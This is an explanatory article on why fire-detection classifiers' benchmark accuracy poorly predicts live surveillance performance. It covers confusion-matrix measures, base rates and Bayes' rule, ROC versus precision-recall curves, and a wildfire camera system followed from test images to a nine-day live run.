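# Testing fire-detection classifiers: from accuracy on one image set to reliability in live surveillance

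## What a fire-detection classifier does and what its accuracy score reports

A fire-detection classifier is a program that estimates whether a camera image shows smoke or flame. Fire services run classifiers on networks of hilltop cameras to find wildfires early, and developers also build them for security cameras in buildings and streets. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn to recognise smoke and flame from images people have labelled. Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test images that it labels correctly, and the reported figure is often above 95%. Accuracy does not measure what control room staff need to know, which is how many alarms will be false, how many fires the system will miss, and how late the alarms will come.

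### From camera to dispatch

ALERTCalifornia, a network managed by the University of California San Diego, is a large working example. It had more than 1,200 cameras by June 2026 (Security Today, 2026). The cameras sweep a full circle about every two minutes, according to FOX Weather's *How AI is being used to fight wildfires in California*. In *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024) collected one still image, or frame, per minute from a similar network in the western United States. That comes to 1,440 frames per camera per day, or about 187,000 a day from 130 cameras.

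The classifier gives each frame a score between 0 and 1. The model rates a frame that scores 0.8 as more like fire than one that scores 0.6, but 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of fire. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two public models on the same test images with the threshold at 0.5. One missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. Limiting misses to 5% required thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42, respectively. A buyer therefore can't judge how much fire or smoke a model will miss at a threshold of 0.5 until someone has measured that particular model.

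A fire that burns in view for an hour can push dozens of frames over the classifier's threshold, which would produce dozens of alerts if each frame triggered one. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a typical remedy. The system requires a score of 0.40 for flame and a higher score, 0.55, for smoke, because clouds, steam and grey surfaces are often mistaken for smoke. It discards detections of implausible size or colour, waits until a detection persists over several consecutive frames before sending an alert, and then suppresses repeats from the same spot for a while. On 25 harmless video clips, the bare model raised an alarm on 13 and the full system on one. On 24 clips with fire or smoke, the bare model detected all 24 and the full system 23. Both used the same neural network, so the network's accuracy alone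 would have been a poor guide to the alarms.

In California, the alert goes to a command center of CAL FIRE, the state fire service. A red box on the screen marks the suspicious patch, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported. According to GovTech, a trained officer then looks at the camera feed, decides whether it shows a fire, and sends crews if it does.

### Whole images, boxes and the size of the fire

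A classifier in the strict sense gives one answer per frame. An object detector does more: it draws boxes around suspected smoke or flame and scores each box. A detector can do a classifier's job once a rule turns its boxes into a single score. The usual rule takes the highest box score. Another, called noisy-OR, lets weak evidence add up:

score = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three highest box scores. A frame with three boxes at 0.3 scores 0.3 under the first rule and 0.66 under the second, so at a threshold of 0.5 the choice of rule decides whether anyone hears about it.

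Detectors also have their own measure, mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when their boxes closely overlap the ones people drew. A slightly misplaced box lowers mAP but doesn't affect the alarm, so mAP can look much worse than alarm performance. Sandireddy's two detectors had an mAP of about 0.75, yet they scored a randomly chosen fire image higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99% of the time.

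The apparent size of the fire matters more than any of this. Flames near a street camera may fill much of the frame, while a young wildfire several kilometres away is a grey smudge. Lostanlen and colleagues found that the average bounding box around smoke covers 14% of the image in SmokeFrames, about 1% in the still images of their own PyroNear set, and 0.175% in a wildfire set called Fuego. Dumitru and Spînu's size check rejects anything under 0.3% of the frame, which may be sensible in a car park but would exclude the average Fuego plume.

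At that size, a single frame may not contain enough information. *Smoke is a behavior*, a demonstration by the open-source wildfire project Pyronear, tracks each possible plume across frames about 30 seconds apart, because one frame is not enough to distinguish a faint wisp from cloud or fog. Recent general-purpose AI models also miss many smoke frames. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 wildfire-camera frames taken 5 to 40 minutes after a plume became visible. The models detected 51% to 64% of the smoke frames and flagged at most 2.4% of the clear ones. With a reference frame for comparison, they detected 55% to 74%, but four of the six also produced more false positives.

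### Training, validation and test images

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make decisions during development, such as when to stop training or where to put the threshold. The test set should stay untouched until the end, because each decision based on a set of images fits the model a little more closely to those images and gradually raises its score on them.

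*An open-access fire detection image dataset for research in computer vision* (Matin, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical small collection of 1,112 original images from 120 YouTube videos. Its official split assigns 70% of the images to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing, which leaves about 167 test images. Frames from one video look alike, so if they are divided between the training and test sets, a model may train on a near-copy of a test image, a fault known as leakage. Lostanlen and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all images of one fire in the same set where the file names made that possible.

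### The measures

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, half of which show fire. A confusion matrix is a table that sorts these images by the model's answer and the correct answer.

| | Model flags fire | Model does not flag fire |
|---|---|---|
| 500 images with fire | 480 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) |
| 500 images without fire | 10 (false positives) | 490 (true negatives) |

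All the usual measures come from these four cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all images that the model labels correctly: (480 + 490) / 1,000 = 97%.
- Recall is the share of fire images that it flags: 480 / 500 = 96%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of fire-free images that it flags: 10 / 500 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really show fire: 480 / 490 = 98%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 97%.

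Accuracy would be 97% whether all 30 errors were missed fires or none were. Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the table, so adding more fire-free images of the same kind would not change either. Precision uses both rows, and it falls when fire is rarer than in the test set.

### What some high scores rest on

In *FireNet*, Jadon, Omama and colleagues (2019) trained an early example of a network small enough to run on a cheap single-board computer. They used 2,425 training images and tested the network mainly on videos they had filmed themselves. In *FSDNet*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested a larger network on two older public collections, DS1 and DS2. In *FireLite*, Hasan, Prince and colleagues (2024) used a smaller network than FireNet, with 34,978 trainable parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) compared with FireNet's 646,818. In *Revolutionizing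 Wildfire Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Malladi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard network, VGG16, to D-Fire, a public collection of about 21,500 images.

| Model | Test images | With fire / without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireNet | Frames from 62 videos, plus hard fire-free images | roughly two-thirds / one-third | 93.91% |
| FSDNet | DS1: 31 video clips, 74 minutes | 14 / 17 clips | 99.82% |
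| FSDNet | DS2: 226 still images | 119 / 107 | 91.15% |
| FireLite | 243 images, apparently web photos and samples of older sets | 118 / 125 | 99.18% |
| VGG16 | D-Fire test set: 4,306 images | 2,301 / 2,005 | 97.5% |

FireLite's 99.18% accuracy corresponds to two errors in 243 images, both false positives. Each image accounts for about 0.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract instead gives 98.77%, which would correspond to three errors. FireLite missed none of the 118 fire images, but even if those images were fully independent, its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5% (at 95% confidence).

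Hasan and colleagues compare FireLite's accuracy with FireNet's 93.91%, which is five points lower. The two models were probably tested on different images. FireLite's score comes from 243 images, a tenth of the 2,425 that Jadon and colleagues used to train FireNet, and the FireLite paper's conclusion calls the score "validation accuracy", which suggests that the 243 were held out from that set. Jadon and colleagues measured FireNet's 93.91% on separate footage that they had chosen to be difficult.

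Jadon and colleagues report 1.95% false positives and 4.13% false negatives for FireNet. These figures and the accuracy add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all test images. Together with the reported recall of 94%, they imply that about two-thirds of the images showed fire and that the model flagged around 6% of the fire-free ones, three times the rate a reader would take from the 1.95% figure.

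FSDNet's accuracy depended on the test set. It was nearly perfect on DS1 but made 20 errors in 226 images on DS2, with 11 false positives and 9 misses. DS1 has the same make-up as a collection that Jadon and colleagues had already criticised for containing many similar images. Zhu and colleagues also took some of their training data from DS1 and DS2, so test images may have leaked into the training set.

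The D-Fire result comes from far more images, and the paper's table gives a recall of 99% for fire. The text mentions 186 false positives, but an accuracy of 97.5% on 4,306 images would mean only about 108 errors in total, so the 186 cannot come from the same result.

### What such a score is good for

None of this makes benchmark scores useless. They are the fairest cheap way to compare models, provided the models face the same images. On the D-Fire test set, one of Sandireddy's detectors had a recall of 95.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.4% at a threshold of 0.25. Dumitru and Spînu's unfiltered model had 89.7% and 19.4% on the same 4,306 images. It was worse on both counts, so a poorly chosen threshold cannot be the whole explanation. (Sandireddy's detectors had learned from D-Fire's own training images, which probably helped.)

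A test set also shows which parts of a system work badly. When Dumitru and Spînu switched on their size, colour and score filters for still images, recall fell from 89.7% to 53.6%, and the colour filter accounted for over half of the fire and smoke images that the filters rejected. They reasonably defend the filters as preparation for the later check across video frames, but a developer would want to know about the colour filter's effect before installing the system. The test is also easy to repeat. Sandireddy ran each detector once, saved the boxes and used them to compare every rule and threshold. A team can do the same after each change to a model, without cameras or staff, and has little reason to run a live trial of a model that does badly.

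### What has to hold in the control room

Carrying the score over to live surveillance takes several further assumptions.

- The cameras in service produce the same kind of images as the test set. Matin and colleagues warn that YouTube footage may over-represent large flames and dramatic smoke, and Zhu and colleagues dropped scenes from their own image collection when flame and smoke filled less than 30% of the picture. A hillside camera at dawn supplies neither kind.
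- Fire is as common in service as in the test set. Most of the sets above are about half fire, and no working camera sees anything close to that.
- The test images are independent of the training images and of one another. Fifty frames of one fire are much closer to one test than to fifty.
- The score counts what the control room counts, which is fires and alerts. Units slip easily even within one table. Zhu and colleagues compare FSDNet's false-positive rate of 0.07% on DS1 with 11.76% for an older method. The older figure is exactly 2 of the 17 fire-free clips, whereas 0.07% is far too small to come from 17 clips and must count frames.
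- Somebody knows what each error costs. Accuracy treats a missed fire and a false alarm as equally bad, and F1 does much the same. Neither registers delay: a model that overlooks a plume for its first twenty minutes loses no more than one that overlooks the same number of frames later on.
- The staff respond to alerts in a known way. An officer can dismiss a true alert or take ten minutes to open it, and an image set contains no officers.

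## One system followed from its test score to live cameras

One smoke detector has an unusually complete public record of results, from test images to live cameras. *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning* (Govil, Welch and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on small pieces of images, then on whole images, then on 65 live cameras for nine days. The detector was 99.67% accurate on the pieces and 91% accurate on the whole images. On the live cameras, 21% of its alerts showed a real fire.

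The system dates from 2019, so its results don't show how well current detectors perform, but it is still useful as an example because few developers publish all three measurements. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (Ranadive, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a validation accuracy of 91.6% and live detection times for 869 smoke events, but no count of live false alarms. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* quotes a CAL FIRE official who credits ALERTCalifornia with alerting the service to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any emergency call. The article gives no figures for false alarms or missed fires. *Detecting Wildfire Smoke Onset from Fixed View Camera Networks* (Muksimova and Umirzakova, 2026) reports 0.21 false alarms per camera-day (one camera watched for one day), but the tests used recorded sequences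 of known fires.

### Cutting the image into squares

The cameras belong to HPWREN, a research network, and are fixed on mountain tops in Southern California. Govil and colleagues used a standard neural network, Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Shrinking a six-megapixel photograph to that size would erase a small plume, so they cut each photograph into slightly overlapping squares, about 74 per image on the live cameras. The neural network scores each square separately.

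For training, the team matched state fire records to the camera archive, and volunteers marked the smoke in about 8,500 images from the early phases of past fires. Shifting and mirroring the marked areas turned these into about 85,000 smoke squares. The team added a similar number of fire-free squares, choosing fog and cloud because they resemble smoke. The first models raised far too many false alarms. Every few weeks the team added the latest false alarms to the fire-free squares and retrained the network, and they credit this routine with most of the improvement.

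### 99.67% on squares

The first measurement used a validation set of 10% of the squares. That is roughly 17,000 squares, so 99.67% accuracy means about 56 errors.

Nobody in a control room looks at squares, though, and an image with 74 of them gives the network 74 chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flagged 0.33% of fire-free squares and its errors were independent. The share of fire-free images with at least one flagged square would then be

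1 − 0.9967⁷⁴ ≈ 22%

An error rate that looks negligible on squares could therefore make the system useless on whole images.

### 91% on hand-picked images

For the second measurement, the team chose 250 full-sized images and made the choice deliberately hard, with faint, distant smoke among the fire images and clouds and fog among the rest. A fire-free image counted as correct only if every square stayed below the threshold. A smoke image counted as correct if at least one square exceeded it. (Taken literally, this rule credits a hit even when the flagged square holds a cloud and the smoke is elsewhere in the picture.)

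| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images with smoke | 86 | 14 |
| 150 images without smoke | 8 | 142 |

Accuracy was 228 out of 250, or 91%. Recall was 86%. Precision was 86 out of 94, which is also about 91%.

The network flagged 5% of the fire-free images, well below the 22% expected from the validation error. This is probably because the validation squares included many that earlier versions had misclassified, whereas even a difficult photograph is mostly plain hillside and sky.

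The score may still be somewhat too high, because other frames of the same fires stayed in the training set and the team repeatedly used the same 250 images. In the published peer-review record, Govil and colleagues told a reviewer that they mainly used accuracy and F1 to compare versions of the model.

### Nine days on 65 cameras

The third measurement ran from 23 to 31 October 2019. The team scanned each camera once a minute on days of peak fire danger and less often otherwise, averaging one image every four or five minutes.

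| Stage | Count | In proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Images scanned | 184,160 | 315 per camera-day |
| Squares scored | 13,568,602 | 74 per image |
| Squares scoring above 0.5 | 5,273 | 1 in about 2,600 squares |
| Images with a square above the adjusted threshold | 1,873 | 1 in 98 images |
| Alerts after grouping repeats | 494 | 55 a day |
| Alerts showing a real fire | 103 | 21% of alerts |

Two rules stand between the 5,273 squares and the 494 alerts. The first adjusts the threshold. Govil and colleagues had noticed that certain squares scored high at the same time each day, probably because of fog, haze or reflected sunlight. For each square, the system looks up the highest score of the past three days within a two-hour window around the current time, and sets the threshold halfway between that score and 1:

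threshold = (highest recent score + 1) / 2

A square that has scored 0 keeps a threshold of 0.5, and one that has reached 0.4 gets 0.7. This cut false positives by 30%. The paper describes the three days and the two hours as arbitrary choices. It does not report how many real fires the system missed or detected late because of the higher threshold. There must be some risk of that, because in a valley that fills with fog every morning, the system would need stronger evidence of smoke each time.

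The second rule prevents repeat alerts. After sending an alert from a camera, the system sends no more from it until a full hour has passed without detectable smoke. If the system keeps mistaking a bank of cloud for smoke, it can go hours without sending another alert from that camera, even if a real fire starts in the same view.

That left 391 false alarms, or 43 a day, which is about 0.66 per camera per day. The 103 correct alerts came from fewer than 103 fires, because several cameras sometimes saw the same fire.

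### Why precision fell from 91% to 21%

The network did not get worse at recognising fire-free images. Even if all 1,873 flagged images had been fire-free, it would have wrongly flagged about 1% of the images it scanned, compared with 5% of the hand-picked set. Unless it also missed smoke in thousands of images, its accuracy per image was around 99%. A developer could truthfully have published that figure even though four out of five alerts were wrong.

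The biggest change was that far fewer images showed a fire. The hand-picked set had three fire-free images for every two with smoke. On a working camera, nearly every image is fire-free, so a small error rate on those images produces more false alerts than real ones.

Precision was also calculated over images on the test set but over alerts in the field. Grouping reduces a long fire to a single correct alert, while a cloud that the network misclassifies once still produces one false alert. This probably lowered precision in the field, but the published counts do not show by how much.

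Nobody had selected the weather for the live test, and clouds caused most of the false alarms. The nine days included Santa Ana winds, the dry winds that raise fire danger in Southern California, so real fires were probably more common than usual. In a quieter period with 20 correct alerts and the same 391 false ones, precision would have been 5%.

*FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021), which presents a later detector for the same camera network, describes the result as a 79% false-positive rate, meaning that 79% of alerts were false. A reader who took the figure for the share of fire-free images flagged would overstate that share about eightyfold.

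### Whether the hand-picked set could have predicted the field result

Someone with only the 250-image test might have tried to forecast the live run by applying its false-positive rate to the number of images scanned:

8 / 150 × 184,160 ≈ 9,800 flagged images

The system flagged 1,873 images, and some of those showed real smoke. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this count and the number of false alarms expected from the test. Because the test had only 150 fire-free images, the true false-alarm rate for images of that kind could have been from about 2% to 10%, but even a 2% rate would have meant around 4,000 false alarms.

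The live counts give a rough idea of how much of the gap came from easier images and how much from the adjusted threshold. The 5,273 squares above 0.5 came from at most 5,273 images, so the system would have flagged far fewer than 9,800 images even without the adjusted threshold. This part of the gap arose because the team had picked difficult fire-free images for the test, while ordinary days contain many easy ones. The rest of the drop, to 1,873, comes from the adjusted threshold and from images with more than one high-scoring square. The 250-image test could not have included the adjustment, which needs three days of earlier footage from each camera.

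The validation error rate of 0.33% is also too high. On 13.6 million squares, it would mean about 45,000 wrong answers, more than eight times the number of squares that scored above 0.5.

So the hand-picked set overstated how often the system would flag a fire-free image, and its 91% precision greatly overstated how likely an alert was to be a real fire. A test set can make a system look better or worse than it is in use, and choosing harder images does not fix this. Hard images are useful for comparing versions of a model, which is what the team wanted them for.

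For this system, a better test score did not bring fewer live false alarms. *Machine Learning based Smoke Detection* (Govil, 2019) described an earlier version in May 2019. Like the October version, it was tested on 100 smoke images and 150 others. Its F1 was 0.85, and it raised 0.5 false alarms per camera view per day. By October, F1 had risen to 0.89 and the false alarm rate to 0.66. Different weather or more frequent scanning may well explain the increase in false alarms.

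### Whether 43 false alarms a day is too many

Govil and colleagues defend the result by arguing that people are bad at watching 65 nearly motionless pictures but can easily judge a single image for a few seconds every ten minutes or so. The load was even lighter by their own counts, since 55 alerts a day averages one every 26 minutes, although the alerts may well have come in clusters.

This is a fair argument for 65 cameras, and it shows why a system with 21% precision can still be acceptable. But it does not scale well, because the same rate on a network of 1,200 cameras would produce about 800 false alarms a day.

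It also assumes that people keep checking each alert with the same care, and Govil became less sure of that after running a later version for a year. In *Lessons learned from operating a public wildfire detection system*, Govil (2021) wrote that users are "less tolerant of false positives than they claim to be", probably because a run of false alerts makes the next one seem less urgent. By then the team had added more filters. One removes the part of the picture well above the horizon, where most of the clouds are. Another scores four more squares shifted diagonally around each suspicious square and drops the detection if none of them scores above 0.5. With these and other changes, the system raised about 20 false alarms a day across 100 cameras, or 0.2 per camera-day.

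### Delay and missed fires

The nine-day run also let the team measure detection delay, which neither image set allowed. For each fire the system caught, the team searched the archive for the first image with any visible smoke. The median delay from that image to detection was 13.5 minutes. A quarter of detections took longer than 17.75 minutes, and the slowest took 50. Fire personnel told the team that people in California typically report a fire by phone within 15 minutes of ignition, so a typical detection came at about the time of the first call.

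The network had looked much better in one archived example. In images of the destructive 2018 Holy Fire, it detected smoke four minutes after the smoke became visible and eight minutes before the first emergency call.

As Dewangan and colleagues point out, Govil and colleagues did not report how many fires the live system missed. This leaves a large gap in the record. The delay figures exclude missed fires, since a fire that never triggers an alert has no detection time. The 86% recall on hand-picked images can't substitute for the missing number either. The network has many chances to detect a fire that stays in view for an hour, which should push the share of fires caught above 86%, but the raised thresholds and silenced cameras push it down. To count the misses, the team would have needed a list of fires compiled independently of the detector. Much of that list could have come from the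 state records they had used to find training images.

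## How many alarms will be false when fires are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on the model's recall, its false-positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of the camera's images that contain fire. A test set measures recall and the false-positive rate, but usually about half of its images contain fire, so the precision it yields applies only to a camera with the same base rate. Anyone with an estimate of the real base rate can recalculate precision with one short formula.

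### Bayes' rule applied to alarms

Frames that show fire and that the model flags make up a share of recall × base rate of everything the camera takes. Frames that show no fire but that the model flags anyway make up false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision compares the correct flags with all flags:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

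This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a fire into the probability of a fire given an alarm.

Suppose a model has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one in 10,000 of a camera's frames shows fire. In a million frames, the model would detect 99 of the 100 that show fire and wrongly flag 9,999 that don't.

| | Frames | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| With fire | 100 | 99 |
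| Without fire | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are for real fires, so precision is about 1%. On a test set where half the images show fire, the same model has a precision of 99%.

At one frame a minute, the model wrongly flags about 14 frames per camera per day. Correct flags average one a week, although they would cluster during a fire.

The rule is easier to reason with when written as odds:

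odds that an alarm is real = (recall / false-positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of fire by 99, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lift it to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, which is one false alarm in 10,000 frames here.

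### A program that never reports a fire

On the same stream, a program that always outputs "no fire" is 99.99% accurate, compared with 99% for the model that finds nearly every fire frame. When fire is this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on performance on fire-free frames, and a program that never flags anything gets all of those right.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a milder example, in which 1% of cases are positive. A program that always answers "negative" is 99.0% accurate, while a model that finds 80 of the 100 positives is 94.9% accurate. In another example, recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10% while the base rate falls from one in two to one in 1,000. Precision drops from 88.9% to 0.8%, but accuracy rises from 85% to 90%.

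### Axelsson's argument about alarm systems

The classic statement of the problem for alarm systems is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which considers programs that search a computer system's activity logs for signs of an attack. In its example, a small installation logs a million records and suffers two attacks each day, and each attack leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 attack-related records per million.

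A detector that catches every attack would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% of attacks would have 58% real alarms, so the detection rate affects this share fairly little. If the detector caught every attack but had a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what such a system can do.

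The argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms, and the evidence for that part is weaker. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if half of them were false, even when there was time to check them all. No one had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. Wildfire staff may tolerate a lower share of real alarms, such as the 21% in the nine-day live run, because checking an image takes seconds and investigating a suspected computer attack presumably takes much longer.

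### How rare fire is in front of a camera

The base rate for a camera is the number of minutes with fire in view divided by the total minutes it runs. For a camera that runs all year, or 525,600 minutes, a base rate of one in 10,000 means about 53 minutes of visible fire. If the same camera has one 40-minute fire in view each month, its base rate is about one in 1,100.

Two rough estimates suggest a plausible range for how often the mountain-top cameras in Southern California show smoke. The nine-day live run in October 2019 produced 103 correct alerts in 585 camera-days. If each fire stayed in view for 40 minutes, about one frame in 200 showed smoke. Fire danger was high during the run, and the estimate leaves out any fires the system missed. The lower estimate comes from a public library of fires seen by the same camera network, which holds 315 sequences from 101 cameras over about five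 years, or 0.6 per camera per year. At 40 minutes each, that is about one frame in 20,000. The library is unlikely to include every fire, so the true average is probably higher.

A warehouse camera may never record a fire in its working life, so almost every alarm it raises will be false, however good the model is.

### SmokeyNet's scores at realistic base rates

Dewangan and colleagues published FIgLib, the Fire Ignition Library, together with a smoke detector called SmokeyNet. The library contains 24,800 images from June 2016 to July 2021. A typical sequence has one frame a minute, from 40 minutes before the first visible smoke to 40 minutes after it, so about half the frames show smoke. The team left out 45 sequences, mostly because they were shot at night, in black and white, or doubtful, and split the rest by fire to prevent leakage between the training and test sets. The test set has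 62 fires and about 4,900 images.

SmokeyNet cuts each frame and the one before it into 45 overlapping tiles, checks each tile for changes between the two frames, and combines the results into one prediction for the whole image. On the test set, its accuracy was 83.5%, its precision 89.8% and its recall 76.5%.

The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate, but Bayes' rule can be run backwards to find it. With equal numbers of smoke and smoke-free frames:

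false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.7645 × 0.1016 / 0.8984 ≈ 8.6%

If exactly half of the test frames showed smoke, the accuracy would be 83.9%, slightly above the published figure. All three scores are consistent if 51% of the frames show smoke, and the false-positive rate is then 9.1%. The difference from an even split is too small to matter here.

Ranadive and colleagues built a detector for a different camera network and published all four cells of its confusion matrix, which makes it a useful comparison. Its recall was 89.6% and its false-positive rate was 7.5%. The table assumes that each detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same as fire becomes rarer.

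| Frames that show smoke | SmokeyNet's precision | Precision of the detector by Ranadive and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.12% |

At one frame a minute, SmokeyNet would wrongly flag about 124 frames per camera per day. If it ran only during twelve hours of daylight, which is closer to what its test images cover, it would wrongly flag about 62.

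Ranadive and colleagues reported a precision of 82.9%, lower than SmokeyNet's 89.8%, but only 29% of their images showed wildfire smoke. At equal base rates, their detector has the higher precision in every row. This doesn't settle which detector is better, because the two image sets may differ in difficulty, but it does show that published precisions aren't comparable until they are adjusted to the same base rate.

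Accuracy can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Wildfire Smoke Detection System*, tested a later model on FIgLib and beat SmokeyNet's accuracy, with 84.7%. Their precision was 88.7% and their recall 79.8%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 10.1%. The gain came from finding more smoke, at the price of more false positives. On a live camera, that would mean about 146 wrongly flagged frames a day instead of 124. (A higher threshold might reverse the order again, since each score describes a model at only one setting.)

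Dewangan and colleagues warn that the even split in their own image set does not represent real use, where visible smoke is much rarer, and that it may lead models to raise more false positives on real footage. They suggest adding unlabelled images from the camera archive to the training material. The table's arithmetic leaves out this effect. A model may label too many images as fire if half of its training images show fire, and then even the 8.6% would be too low. It could also be too high, because ordinary days in the nine-day run described earlier were easier than hand-picked images, so the table is only a guide to orders of magnitude.

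Staff also learn little when the detector raises no alarm. If one frame in 10,000 shows smoke, a frame that SmokeyNet leaves unflagged has about a one in 39,000 chance of showing smoke. This chance is low mostly because fires are rare, and SmokeyNet still misses almost a quarter of the smoke frames.

### Why a ROC curve can look excellent

Recall and the false-positive rate both change with the threshold. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen fire image scores higher than a randomly chosen fire-free one, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that guesses at random scores 0.5. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. For a model that guesses at random, the area under this curve, often called average precision, is roughly equal to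 the base rate.

The ROC curve doesn't change when fires become rarer, because recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common fires are. Baygin and colleagues showed this by taking 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeating every negative score 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. The ROC area was 0.866 both times, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example with a stronger model. When the base rate dropped from 50% to 5%, its ROC area stayed at 0.934, but its average precision fell from 0.918 to 0.463.

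Fire detectors show the same gap. Sandireddy tested two detectors, and both had ROC areas of at least 0.99. The one described earlier, with 95.7% recall and a 2.4% false-positive rate, is near the top left corner of the ROC plot, as a good model should be. If one frame in 10,000 showed fire, its precision at that point would be 0.4%.

The scale of a ROC plot is part of the problem. At that base rate, at least half the alarms can be real only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.01%. On a plot ten centimetres wide, all such rates lie within a hundredth of a millimetre of the left edge.

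### Whether precision-recall curves are the better choice

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the best-known case for using precision-recall plots when one class is rare. Many researchers have since claimed, more broadly, that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better score for any unbalanced problem. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this claim is wrong. They found it in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it.

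They start by writing the two areas in the same form:

ROC area = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

Here t is a threshold set at the score of each fire image in turn, FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at that threshold, and flagged(t) is the share of all images that score above it. The only difference that depends on the model is the division by flagged(t). Few images score above a high threshold, so dividing by flagged(t) gives much more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring images, whereas the ROC area gives all mistakes in the ranking equal weight.

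The choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, and rarity alone doesn't decide that. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for tasks such as cancer screening, where missing a case does serious harm. They recommend the precision-recall area where false positives are the main concern. They also show that the precision-recall area can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. On a camera network, that could mean choosing a model that does better on fire-prone hillsides and worse where smoke is rare. Their proof needs strong assumptions, though, and the effect was mild in their real data.

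Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) add in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that a reader who knows the base rate can calculate precision from a ROC curve. The same point on their simulated curve gives a precision of 0.87 with one positive for every nine negatives, and 0.39 with one for every 99. They also found that neither subtracting the base rate from the area under the precision-recall curve nor dividing the area by it makes results comparable across datasets with different base rates. For users who care most about the top-scoring cases, they propose measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a fixed false-positive rate, such as 10%. Fire cameras would need a far lower limit, since SmokeyNet's false-positive rate of 8.6% is already below 10%.

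These objections to using the areas as all-purpose scores are right, but the advice about cancer screening transfers badly to fire cameras. A missed fire is certainly serious, but a low threshold helps only if somebody can check every flagged frame, and nobody can when there are thousands of fire-free frames for every fire frame. A high ROC area can also hide poor performance at the thresholds a fire camera needs. Wang and colleagues raised their model's ROC area from 0.765 to 0.900 with a new way of choosing fire-free training examples, on a test set in which 7% of images showed smoke. They note that the change does not work well where precision is high and recall is low, which they accept because they put recall first, but a detector has to operate in that range if most of its alarms are to be real.

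Neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve is much use for deciding whether to install a system. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, also says that neither area reflects the workload that false positives create. A buyer needs the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the system will use, and a base rate for fires. A precision-recall curve redrawn for that base rate is a good way to present them, and McDermott and colleagues distinguish showing a curve to users from ranking models by its area.

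### Correcting a model's probabilities for a new base rate

Some classifiers produce scores that work as probabilities on images like those in training: of the images that score 0.9, about 90% show fire. Such a probability has the training base rate built into it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. For two classes it is

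corrected probability = s × (b₂ / b₁) / [s × (b₂ / b₁) + (1 − s) × (1 − b₂) / (1 − b₁)]

where s is the model's probability, b₁ is the base rate in training and b₂ is the base rate in use.

Suppose a model learned from images that were half fire, and it now watches a camera where one frame in 1,000 shows fire. A score of 0.9 becomes

0.9 × 0.002 / (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 1.998) ≈ 0.9%

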